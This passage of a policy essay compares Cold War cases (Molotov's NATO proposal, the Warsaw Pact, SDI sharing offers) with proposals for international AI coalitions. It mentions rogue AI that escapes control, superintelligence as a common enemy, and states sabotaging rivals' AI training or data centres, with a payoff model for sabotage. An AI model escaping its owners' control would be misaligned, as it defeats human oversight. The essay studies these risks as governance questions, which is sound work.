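Molotov's memorandum to the Soviet leadership of 26 March 1954, published as *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954*, proposed replying that the Soviet Union would accept the United States as a party to the European treaty and was ready to discuss joining NATO. Molotov thought the West would most likely refuse, which would expose NATO as a bloc directed against other countries. He worried that a direct request would make a refusal humiliating, so he recommended vague wording. If the West agreed, he thought it would be a great success,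 because Soviet membership would "radically change the character of the pact" and undermine the plans to rearm West Germany. He would then have raised the question of American bases in Europe.

The Soviet Union sent the notes to Britain, France and the United States on 31 March. Euromaidan Press' *Why did Soviet Union fail to join NATO in 1954* (2017) reports that the notes still described NATO as an aggressive pact, but said that this could change if the Soviet Union joined. Time magazine called the proposal astonishing and saw it as a plan to get the Americans out of Europe. In May the three governments replied that Soviet membership would be incompatible with NATO's democratic and defensive aims.

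The memorandum shows that propaganda was a large part of the note's purpose. The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in his commentary on *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954*, points out that Soviet diplomats often cited a proposal's propaganda value to get it approved at home, and could still mean the proposal seriously. Molotov had thought about what he would demand if the answer were yes, but his demands would have ended NATO as its members knew it.

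The refusal suggests that NATO's members had joined for protection from the Soviet Union, not from a danger they shared with it. They also had a practical reason to refuse, since NATO works by consensus and a Soviet member could have blocked every decision. Baruch had tried to remove the Soviet veto from atomic matters, which made his plan less acceptable to Moscow. An AI coalition that wanted to admit its rival would have the same difficulty. The rival would need a veto to protect itself from the other members, but could use it to paralyse the coalition. The coalition might partly solve this by giving the rival warnings and software repairs without a vote on anything else.

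### West Germany and the Warsaw Pact

The French parliament rejected the European army in August 1954, but this helped Molotov only briefly. Western governments decided to bring West Germany into NATO directly, and it joined in early May 1955. On 14 May the Soviet Union, Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania signed the Warsaw Pact. The treaty, reproduced in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Warsaw Pact, 1955*, cites West German rearmament and entry into NATO as reasons for the pact.

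Formally, the Warsaw Pact was more open than NATO. Any state could apply to join, whatever its social system, but the existing members had to agree. The pact would also end if all of Europe signed a collective security treaty. No Western country seriously considered joining, just as few people in Washington had expected Stalin to accept the Marshall Plan on its terms.

### Those who balanced, those who were forced and those who hedged

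| State | Marshall Plan in 1947 | Military position at the end of May 1955 | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, the Low Countries, Norway and Denmark | Joined | In NATO | Balancing against the Soviet Union |
| Czechoslovakia | Accepted, then withdrew | In the Warsaw Pact | Soviet coercion |
| Poland | Planned to attend, then refused | In the Warsaw Pact | Soviet coercion |
| Sweden | Joined | Neutral | Hedging |
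| Finland | Refused | Neutral, with a defence treaty with Moscow | Hedging under Soviet pressure |
| Yugoslavia | Refused | In neither bloc, but allied with Greece and Turkey | Hedging after a break with Moscow |

Sweden accepted American aid but did not want an alliance with the United States. In 1948 and early 1949 it tried to form a Nordic defence union with Norway and Denmark that would stay out of both blocs. The talks failed, partly because Norway wanted a link with the Western powers. Sweden then remained neutral, though it secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war. Its choice suggests that a country can want a coalition's help without wanting to take its side. An AI coalition that linked its software repairs to a military alliance would probably lose some members like Sweden.

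Finland had fewer choices because it had lost two wars against the Soviet Union, owed it reparations and had no ally nearby. It refused Marshall aid, and in April 1948 it signed a treaty promising to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. In exchange, it kept its elections and market economy. It also borrowed from the United States outside the Marshall Plan. Finland fits Walt's exception for weak states with no credible ally, but it gave up much less than Poland.

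Yugoslavia is the most surprising case. Its communist leader, Tito, then seemed to be one of Stalin's most loyal followers, and he had decided not to attend the Marshall Plan conference even before Moscow asked its allies to refuse. But Stalin tried to control him too closely, and in June 1948 the Cominform expelled Yugoslavia. The country's ideology had not changed much, but the danger to it now came from the Soviet Union. Tito soon accepted American economic aid and later weapons, and in 1954 he signed an alliance with Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO. He did not join NATO, and in May 1955 he welcomed the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to Belgrade.

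### What was the Soviet bloc a response to?

Waltz's theory explains well why the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. It was weaker than the United States and could not find an ally to make up the difference, so it built up its own strength. The theory explains alliances less well. The American lead was greatest just after the war, yet Mastny writes that Stalin then felt secure enough to demobilise more of his army than the West believed, and Parrish thinks Stalin still hoped for a settlement with the West. The Soviet Union did not form the Warsaw Pact until ten years later, when it had nuclear weapons of its own. Meanwhile, most of Western Europe allied with the United States, the stronger side.

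A defender of Waltz could answer that the pact's date means little, because Moscow already had treaties with most of its East European allies by 1948. This is a fair point about the Soviet side, but it doesn't explain why the West Europeans allied with the United States, unless one counts only land power in Europe, where the Soviet Union was ahead. Levy and Thompson do roughly this when they distinguish land powers from sea powers.

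German rearmament explains the events of 1954 and 1955 better than American power does. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only fourteen years before the Warsaw Pact, and Molotov's memorandum shows how much he wanted to prevent a new German army. History Today's *The Warsaw Pact* also describes the alliance as a reaction to West Germany's independence and entry into NATO. This supports Walt, since Germany's proximity and frightening record mattered more than its actual strength. But West Germany had no army yet in May 1955, and another treaty with states Moscow already controlled could add little to Soviet security. The pact was probably in part a bargaining chip, since Moscow could offer to dissolve it if the West dissolved NATO.

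Neither explanation accounts for how Moscow treated its own allies. Stalin acted against Poland and Czechoslovakia in July 1947 because they wanted to accept American money. At that time the United States had not threatened to attack anyone, and there was no German army. Moscow's need to control its allies also helps to explain the Warsaw Pact. The peace treaties of 1947 let the Soviet Union keep troops in Hungary and Romania only to protect its supply lines to Austria, and it signed the treaty ending the occupation of Austria on 15 May 1955, the day after it signed the pact. When Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the alliance, Soviet troops overthrew its government. *Marking 50 Years of the Warsaw Pact*, the Wilson Center's account of a conference where historians reassessed the pact, concludes that the pact began as a defensive alliance and ended as a means of coercing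 its members.

The Soviet wish to control Eastern Europe is hard to separate from fear, because invaders had reached Russia through the region. Parrish argues that both sides in 1947 were mainly defending what they had. The Marshall Plan was meant to save Western Europe from collapse, but to Moscow it looked like an attempt to take Eastern Europe away. Jervis's security dilemma describes this well, except that the Soviet leaders were partly right, since American and British officials did hope to loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. Better communication would have removed some of the suspicion, but Moscow would still have wanted to keep the region and the West to open it.

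Schweller's theory is harder to test, because historians disagree about whether Stalin was a satisfied ruler protecting his gains or an expansionist waiting for a chance. Either way, he had reason to refuse a plan that might cost him Eastern Europe. Western European states had both profit and fear as reasons to join, so their membership alone cannot show which mattered more. Sweden took American money but stayed out of NATO, which suggests that profit was not enough to bring it into a military alliance. Yugoslavia turned down American money in 1947 but accepted it after Stalin became its enemy, which suggests that a change in threat could lead a state to accept help it had earlier refused.

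The Soviet Union still showed this distrust when Ronald Reagan later offered to share missile defence. The Warsaw Pact's remaining members dissolved it in 1991. NATO survived, and by 2026 some of its members were asking for access to American AI models.

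## Reagan's offer to share missile defence, 1983 to 1993

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles useless. His speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars. This programme researched weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers and interceptors based in space. A working shield would have broken the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. The treaty was based on the idea that neither country would attack if it could not stop the other from hitting back. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that the threat of retaliation had worked for more than three decades, but he wanted something better. He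 also admitted that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy.

### Why a shield can look like preparation for a first strike

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to make a first strike safe for itself. Even a shield that worked badly could do this. Suppose each side has 5,000 warheads and the United States has a shield that can stop 500. If the Soviet Union launches everything, 4,500 warheads get through and the shield is almost useless. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 90% of the Soviet warheads, only 500 are left to fire back, and the shield stops them all. Without the shield, those 500 would have been more than enough to deter the attack.

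The Soviet Union would also have a reason to fire early in a crisis, because 4,500 of its warheads would get through if it went first and none if it waited.

Giving the Soviet Union an identical shield would not solve the problem by itself, because each side could still strike first and stop the weakened reply. If both sides also cut their arsenals to 500 warheads, each shield could stop even a full attack, and striking first would gain nothing. But making those cuts could be dangerous. If both sides halve their arsenals while only one has a shield, 250 warheads survive the same first strike, and a shield half as large can stop them. Soviet negotiators therefore had good reason to insist on limits to defences as a condition for deep cuts in missiles.

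American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes a US intelligence estimate for 1983, which judged that Moscow would probably have little confidence in its missile defences against a full American attack but would see considerable value in them against a weakened retaliation. Jervis had this danger in mind, that defences can also protect an attacker, when he pointed out that criminals can wear bulletproof vests too.

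### The offer at Reykjavik

Reagan had talked about sharing missile defence technology with Moscow since 1983, and he made the offer directly to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October, Reagan said he understood the Soviet fear that the United States might strike first and use its defences to prevent retaliation. He proposed a treaty that would abolish all offensive ballistic missiles and commit the United States to sharing "the benefits of strategic defense". The defences would then protect both countries against cheating and against the missiles of third countries. Reagan said he was sure, for example, that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, would have used such weapons if he had them.

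Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that handing over its most advanced technology would be a second American revolution, which would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

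Reagan returned to the subject the next morning. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he promised a binding treaty and argued that sharing was in America's own interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. He compared the shield to the gas masks that people kept after countries outlawed poison gas. Gorbachev did not accept the idea of moving together towards defences, and said it was the United States that intended to deploy SDI. He wanted both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years while they made their largest cuts in missiles, and to confine research on defences to laboratories.

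By the end of the Reykjavik summit, Reagan was willing to hold off deploying space-based defences for ten years, but he insisted on the right to develop and test them in the meantime (Los Angeles Times, *The Reykjavik Summit*). He and Gorbachev went home without an agreement.

Reagan's offer was better designed than Gorbachev's reply suggests, because it linked sharing to the abolition of ballistic missiles. In the example above, shared shields make both sides safer only when few missiles are left. But the offer was vague about what Moscow would get. The "benefits" of a defence could mean blueprints, finished equipment or merely a promise of protection, and each would leave the Soviet Union dependent on the United States to a different degree. An AI coalition that promised to share the benefits of its models would be vague in the same way. Reagan's defence also did not exist yet, and a later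 president would have to deliver it. Reagan reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its nuclear weapons after the Second World War, but Moscow had seen that offer, the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to keep the American lead.

The offer was also doubtful for a technical reason. A country that receives a shield's design can study how to get past it, so American officers would have had strong reasons to withhold the most important parts.

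Savranskaya (2025), in *Review Essay 124*, discusses Aaron Bateman's history of SDI and the view that Reagan was sincere in promising not to use it offensively, but that Gorbachev was right about the technology. Weapons that can hit a missile in space can usually hit a satellite too. Attacking targets on the ground is much harder, and Gorbachev's own scientific adviser, Yevgeny Velikhov, thought it would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost. Reagan's sincerity could therefore do little to reassure Moscow about satellites, because the weapons would be able to hit them under any president.

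### The Soviet response

Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build a similar shield and that its response would be "asymmetrical". Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed this response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

The first Soviet programme was fairly symmetrical. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large packages of research, one on ground-based missile defence and the other on defences and anti-satellite weapons in space. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a shield, but did not commit to deploying one. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The defence industry bundled them together with satellites and a space station, probably because presenting them as a response to the Americans was a reliable way to get money.

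Skif, a planned space-based laser for attacking satellites, shows how quickly this approach lost support. In 1985 the Soviet government ordered industry to fly a mock-up as soon as possible. After Reykjavik, officials worried that a test in orbit would undermine their demand for limits on space weapons, and in February 1987 they cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The rocket took off in May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

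Soviet leaders had meanwhile turned to ways of defeating an American shield. On 14 October 1986, two days after the summit, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked for proposals to speed up this work. The plans that followed included:

- engines that burned faster, so that a missile spent less time in its most visible stage
- missiles that spun in flight, so that a laser could not heat one spot for long
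- decoys and manoeuvring warheads
- a version of the largest Soviet missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence many more targets early in the flight
- rockets to destroy the satellites on which the shield depended

Most of these projects used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviet Union did not carry out the missile plans, because they were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Podvig thinks having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms reductions. In September 1987, Moscow stopped making those reductions conditional on limits to SDI.

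This was an inexpensive form of internal balancing, as the earlier sections use the term. A rival that finds a cheap way around a coalition's defences has less reason to join the coalition or to attack it before the defences are finished.

### Did SDI change Soviet policy?

Some American writers credit SDI with helping to win the Cold War by confronting Soviet leaders with a technological race they could not afford and forcing them to make concessions. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, says more modestly that SDI played some role in the end of the Cold War.

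Podvig's documents are strong evidence against the stronger claim. Few of the Soviet projects were new, most never got beyond designs on paper, and he finds no sign that they added much to the burden of military spending. He also finds no evidence that Moscow ever considered trading its strategic missiles for limits on SDI. He concludes that SDI obstructed disarmament and strengthened those in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race.

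The papers of a defence-industry adviser are better evidence of what the Soviet Union spent than of what its leaders feared. SDI clearly affected Soviet diplomacy. It dominated the summits of 1985 and 1986, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev withdrew large concessions on missiles when Reagan would not limit it. But its influence on negotiations does not show that it defeated the Soviet Union economically. At Reykjavik Gorbachev joked that some people thought he was encouraging SDI to increase America's defence costs.

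### The invitation to allies

In March 1985 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, invited 18 allied and friendly countries to take part in the research. Five governments signed general agreements. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports the contracts they had won by the end of March 1989.

| Government | General agreement | Contracts | Value |
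|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1985 | 36 | $56.7 million |
| West Germany | 1986 | 9 | $64.8 million |
| Israel | 1986 | 8 | $141.7 million |
| Italy | 1986 | 6 | about $15 million |
| Japan | 1987 | 1 | $3.0 million |
| France, Canada and the Netherlands | None | 7 | $15.6 million |

France, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Greece and Australia officially declined to take part, though this did not always keep their companies out. Canada's government, for example, declined in September 1985 but left Canadian firms free to bid, and they won four contracts. The Netherlands signed an agreement on a single project, an electromagnetic launcher for projectiles.

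The states that joined wanted contracts, and most were disappointed. The British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, had sought a guarantee of $1.5 billion in work, but Washington refused. By March 1988 British organisations had won about $60 million, according to a junior defence minister, who did not know how many jobs this had created (Hansard, 1988). All foreign contracts came to $297.1 million, about 3% of what the programme had awarded. At least $31.6 million of this went back to American subcontractors.

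States that joined SDI also wanted influence. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had doubts about a shield that might make nuclear deterrence obsolete. In December 1984 she got Reagan to agree that the West was not seeking superiority and would negotiate before deploying anything the treaties restricted. Reagan had not yet invited allies to join SDI, so Britain's influence came from its existing alliance with the United States and hardly depended on joining. West Germany was concerned about who would own the results. Its agreement of March 1986 had a whole part on intellectual property, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Analysis of a Memorandum of Understanding* (1987) compared with American patent law.

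Israel gained the most because its needs matched part of the American programme. One Israeli company received the largest foreign contract, $126.4 million for an experimental missile defence system. GAO found that defence against shorter-range missiles accounted for 69% of the value of all foreign contracts. These missiles threatened Israel and Western Europe far more than the United States, so the allies had a security motive as well as a commercial one. In the Heritage Foundation's *America's Allies Continue to Join the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987), supporters of the programme stressed the growing danger to Western Europe from short-range Soviet missiles.

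Before sharing the technology even with these allies, American officials had to judge whether a transfer fitted policy towards the recipient, whether its advantages outweighed the military risk, and whether the United States would get something of at least equal value in return. Pentagon and foreign embassy officials told GAO that the procedures might take long enough to limit allied participation. Britain and Israel had to pass these tests, so Gorbachev was probably right to think that the Soviet Union would fail them.

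### France and Eureka

France had a particular reason to dislike missile defence because its nuclear force was small. The Soviet Union might respond to SDI with a larger shield of its own. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would block an entire arsenal of 300 but only a tenth of an arsenal of 5,000, so the French force would have lost its value long before the American one. President François Mitterrand also worried that European companies would become subcontractors to an American programme and that the best researchers would go where the funding was.

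In April 1985, a few weeks after Weinberger's invitation, France proposed a European research programme called Eureka. Seventeen countries founded it in Paris that July. Eureka supported civilian work in fields such as computing, robotics and lasers. Companies and laboratories from different countries proposed joint projects, and each government decided whether to help pay for its own participants.

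Britain, West Germany and Italy belonged to Eureka and also signed SDI agreements, so Eureka was not a rival coalition. They were hedging, which was easy because countries could belong to both programmes. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland could also join Eureka, since it had no military purpose. France remained an American ally, and French organisations held two SDI contracts. Eureka resembles the economic prebalancing that Layne describes, except that France had commercial reasons to catch up with the United States and Japan even without SDI. Governments that decline a coalition's AI services might likewise fund a shared research programme without otherwise opposing the coalition.

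### Yeltsin's proposal

In January 1991 the United States narrowed SDI's aim to Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), a planned defence against a small number of missiles launched by accident or without authority. In August a failed coup in Moscow left it unclear for several days who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush then called on the Soviet Union to join in allowing limited defences. In October Gorbachev agreed to discuss the idea and suggested a joint system for detecting missile launches.

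Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, writes that Soviet leaders had rejected such proposals before because they thought no defence could stay limited and no American offer of cooperation was serious. He sees no apparent reason for Gorbachev's change of mind. Lepingwell (1992), in *A Russian Reversal on SDI*, points to better relations with Washington after the coup and to the growing power of Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president.

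The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. On 31 January 1992 Yeltsin told the UN Security Council that Russia was ready to develop, build and jointly operate a global defence system in place of SDI. In their *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992), issued at a summit in Washington on 17 June, Bush and Yeltsin agreed to work on the concept with allies and other interested states. A high-level group would consider a centre for sharing early warnings of missile launches, cooperation on defence technology, and possible changes to existing treaties. By November three teams of Russian and American experts were at work, according to Savelyev's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (1992).

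The talks soon showed that Russia had hoped to share in building the system, while the Americans mainly wanted permission to build their own. In September the Americans proposed removing most of the ABM Treaty's limits and allowing space-based defences after ten years, but their proposal didn't mention any cooperative measures. Podvig could find no record of the Russian reply, but he thinks the proposal was probably poorly received.

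Yeltsin still spoke of "the system of global protection" when he and Bush signed a nuclear arms treaty in January 1993, according to the transcript at the American Presidency Project. But Bill Clinton, who became president that month, had little interest in Star Wars, even in its smaller form. His administration turned to defences against shorter-range missiles, and in July it confirmed the strict reading of the ABM Treaty. From November, American and Russian negotiators argued about which defences the treaty banned. By 1995 Yeltsin was telling the Russian parliament that the arms treaty he had signed with Bush could work only if the ABM Treaty stayed unchanged.

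The project was already in trouble before Clinton's election, so the election doesn't fully explain its failure. Podvig thinks that the United States was never really interested in Russian technology and that neither government was ready for the bureaucratic work of cooperation.

### What had changed between 1986 and 1992?

The technology had changed least, and neither country had a working shield in 1992. The Americans now planned a smaller one, which Savelyev and other Russian supporters argued could never stop a devastating retaliation. Their opponents in the Russian military repeated the argument of 1983. One article in a military newspaper claimed that the United States was improving both its defences and its ability to destroy missiles on the ground, and that this would make Russia's remaining missiles worthless sometime between 2000 and 2005. The date was alarmist, but the logic was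 sound, because a small shield becomes more useful as the other side's arsenal shrinks.

The threat had changed more. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, Russian analysts began to worry about missiles from the south. Shorter-range missiles fired from the Middle East could reach Russia but not the United States. Still, Lepingwell points out that nobody had offered a plausible reason why an Asian or Middle Eastern state would launch a nuclear attack on a country as heavily armed as Russia.

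Russian views of American intentions had changed most, at least among Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin called the United States and the West allies, and some of his advisers treated the joint system as a test of American sincerity. The disagreement inside Russia supports this explanation, because supporters and opponents of the plan knew the same facts about missiles in the Middle East and the state of the technology, but those who still distrusted the United States generally opposed it.

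Russia also had financial reasons to cooperate. Its 1992 defence budget cut weapons purchases by about 80% and research by about 30%, and its missile designers hoped for American contracts. Lepingwell believes economic concerns mattered more to Russia than military ones. This motive is closer to Schweller's bandwagoning for profit than to a shared fear of rogue missiles. It also made Russian support conditional, since Russia had little reason to give up the ABM Treaty if it got no work or technology in return.

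Better American intentions did not lead to much sharing. The SDI office was interested in buying up to $50 million of Russian technology, but Lepingwell saw serious risks in sending American technology to Russia, because Russia might leak it and its democratic government might not last. So Gorbachev's objection of 1986 still applied even when Russia was friendly and asking to join. A coalition that now refuses to give a rival its AI models will probably keep refusing for years after relations improve.

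Launch warnings were easier to share than weapons, because the United States and Russia could start by exchanging processed data, without revealing how their sensors worked, and add more as trust grew. Russia also needed the help, because several of its radars were now in newly independent countries. Even so, progress was slow. In 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, but it never began work.

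## Proposals for a multilateral AI defence project

In 1992 Russia wanted to help build a missile shield, while the United States mainly wanted Russian consent to build its own. Proposals for AI coalitions also differ over who would build the defences. In some, many countries would develop them together, and in others, a few countries would develop them and offer them to states that accept their terms. The proposals also differ on what the coalition would defend against, which largely determines which states could join.

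### Who may join

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a coalition against rogue AI. He uses "rogue AI" to mean any powerful AI system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. He thinks regulation alone cannot stop such systems, because some countries will have weak rules and some organisations will ignore strong ones. His "Plan B" is a network of laboratories in several democracies that would build AI systems able to defeat rogue ones.

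Bengio would leave authoritarian states out because he expects them to put their own power ahead of safety. He also worries that if one country had the best AI and its democracy collapsed, everyone else would be in danger. If several laboratories had similar ability, the others could resist a member that turned authoritarian or let a rogue AI escape. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he later argued that societies should manage the most powerful AI as a global public good because its risks are global. That argument fits less easily with a network limited to democracies.

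Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at the AI company OpenAI, would admit more countries. In his *Chips for Peace* (2024), the United States and its democratic allies would start the coalition. Most other states could join if they regulated frontier models at home, helped spread the benefits of safe ones, and cooperated to keep dangerous ones from non-members. The founders could set these terms because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be eligible. He notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry, and that its success would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. China would then need the coalition least and get its best terms for joining.

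Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). They would secure their chip supplies, slow their adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported their strategy for promoting democracy. Rivals could join only if they gave up competing with the democracies, and Amodei hopes that even the worst adversaries would eventually find themselves better off doing so. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and harms American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

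In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the two main rivals, the United States and China, found and lead a coalition to stop anyone from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. The draft keeps the council small so that it can respond quickly, and most states would have little influence over it.

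Another plan would open membership to every state and begin with middle powers. France, Britain or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could found an international organisation, and the United States and China could join later. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites and develop safe models there. Each member would keep some means of stopping the work, so the plan relies on member states' own deterrents as well as the organisation's rules.

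### What members share and what they give up

Bengio's laboratories would share their discoveries with one another but keep most defensive methods secret from everyone else, because a rogue AI with internet access could use published methods to plan its attacks. They would release safe applications in fields such as medicine to the whole world, and probably some safety methods too. The laboratories would be independent non-profits funded mostly by governments, and their rules would forbid them from seeking military or economic dominance. A member government would therefore pay for a very powerful technology that it could not use against its competitors.

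Outsiders would find it hard to check that members kept to the ban on dominance. The laboratories would work in secret and cooperate closely with members' security agencies to deploy the defences. Bengio himself compares the secrecy to that of military research. The secrecy might well be necessary, but it would also hide any breach, so a rival could reasonably suspect a weapons programme.

Members of O'Keefe's proposed coalition could choose from several benefits, including cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power and cash. He wants recipient countries to help design these benefits, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But he sees a danger in being too generous, since a state could accept computers and model weights and then leave. Offering remote access instead would reduce this danger for the provider but leave the member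 more exposed to abandonment.

Members would write common safety standards into their own laws, and the organisation's inspectors and other members would check that they comply. Members that commit serious violations would be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also cut off states that never join, by barring advanced chip exports to any country whose AI regulation an international agency has not certified. The paper also proposes that the United States and its allies train the largest models in a joint public-private project. A chip ban penalises states for staying out without making membership more attractive, so a state might sign mainly to keep its chip supply.

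MIRI's agreement offers members assurance that other members are not building superintelligence, instead of AI services. The United States and China would each give up the chance to build it first, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check that the other was complying.

Members of the open plan would give up control of most of their advanced chips in return for approved use of the organisation's models. Their shares of computing power could reflect population and need. The votes of about 30% of members would be enough to switch off the chips, so in an organisation of twenty, a rival and five allies could stop a project it feared. The Baruch Plan would have given the Soviet Union no such protection against punishment. The same six states could stop a project that everyone else wanted, much as a Soviet veto could have paralysed NATO. As a last resort, a single state could attack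 the data centres, which the organisation would build in remote places to limit casualties.

The founders would also warn states outside the organisation that developing very advanced AI on their own might lead to sabotage or even missile strikes. The warning is meant to show everyone how dangerous a race would be, but Washington or Beijing might see an open invitation that came with it as an ultimatum.

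| Proposal | Who may join | What members share | What they give up | Main danger | Expected response of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network (2023) | Democracies | Research on defensive AI | The use of that research for dominance | Rogue AI | Cooperate on safety because they share the fear |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Most states that accept the terms | Access to models, computing power, training or money | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | Misuse and accidents | Join for the benefits and the chips |
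| Amodei's entente | Democracies, then states that support them | The benefits of powerful AI | Competition with the democracies | Autocracies with powerful AI | Hold out until isolation makes joining the better choice |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China first | Information and enforcement | Progress towards superintelligence | Superintelligence itself | Some resist, and the coalition has to stop them |
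| Open-membership plan | Any state | Chips and jointly developed models | Control of most of their advanced chips | Rogue AI and concentrated power | Join after warnings and persuasion |

### AI as a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the United States and China could work together as rivals have done in wartime. Spain and Venice competed for control of the Mediterranean but fought the Ottoman Empire together in 1571. Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War less than forty years after fighting each other at Waterloo. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. These partners didn't have to trust each other much, because each thought the common enemy was worse.

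These cases show that rivals can form such alliances, but not how often they do so when they should, because MIRI lists only coalitions that formed. The states that Qin conquered one by one also had a common enemy. So did Stalin and the Western powers in 1939, but Stalin made a pact with Hitler and changed sides only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. If governments need a comparable shock before they unite against AI, it may come too late.

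Superintelligence also differs from a hostile army in that some governments and companies hope to control it, so they see it as a possible weapon as well as a possible enemy. In 1941 neither Churchill nor Stalin could hope to take command of the German army and use it against the other. MIRI expects that some powerful actors will be too tempted by superintelligence for anyone to deter them. It therefore wants a coalition that makes building superintelligence impossible, whereas an alliance such as NATO tries to deter an attack.

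MIRI acknowledges that critics may say the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects the danger to become clearer with time. It adds that coalitions last only as long as their threat, and that wartime allies often plan for what comes next, as they did at the Bretton Woods conference on the world's financial system. But the halt on AI might have to last for decades. Athens and Sparta fell out within about twenty years of defeating Persia together, and the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over the Baruch Plan within a year of the end of the Second World War.

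A narrower coalition could more easily appeal to a common enemy, because rivals can want an escaped AI agent out of their power grids without agreeing that superintelligence would destroy them both. In MIRI's most recent example, which suits this case best, the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State group in Iraq, largely through parallel campaigns. A coalition and its rival could similarly exchange warnings about rogue agents without belonging to the same organisation.

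### Sabotage as a form of balancing

Rivals might attack an AI coalition instead of joining it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that if one great power raced for sole control of superintelligence, the others would interfere, first with covert operations to spoil the training of its models and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. They predicted that the expectation of sabotage would deter every power from trying, and called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

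Sabotage is a form of balancing that weakens the leader, whereas the usual forms, arming and finding allies, strengthen a state's own side. A state can carry out sabotage without partners, and a cyberattack may cost far less than a frontier model.

The prediction holds only if rivals believe that the project could let its owner dominate them or could escape its owner's control. They must also recognise the danger in time and expect that sabotage will not start a war worse than the danger.

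A project that only found software flaws and published the repairs would give its rivals little reason to fear it, but they would judge it by the model behind the service. Bengio wants defensive systems to be more intelligent than rogue ones. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks that defences against AI-enabled attacks will work only with comparably powerful AI. If they are right, a project that defends against superhuman AI has to build superhuman AI, and while the model is in training, outsiders will find it hard to tell the project from a bid for dominance. Even if the coalition promised to share only defensive services with other states, it could still use the model for other purposes itself.

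The earlier calculation for the coalition's rival can show how suspicious the rival might have to be for sabotage to be worthwhile. Suppose that breaking the coalition's lead is worth 200 to the rival if the project is a bid for dominance, but only 20 if it is purely defensive. Sabotage has a 40% chance of success and lowers the rival's payoff by 25 whether or not it succeeds. Because it is covert, the rival keeps the free protection it gets as an outsider. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival sees more than about a 24% chance that the project is a bid for dominance. If a greater risk of discovery and retaliation raises the loss from 25 to 50, the rival has to be about 58% sure. A coalition can therefore protect itself by getting better at tracing attacks as well as by reassuring its rivals.

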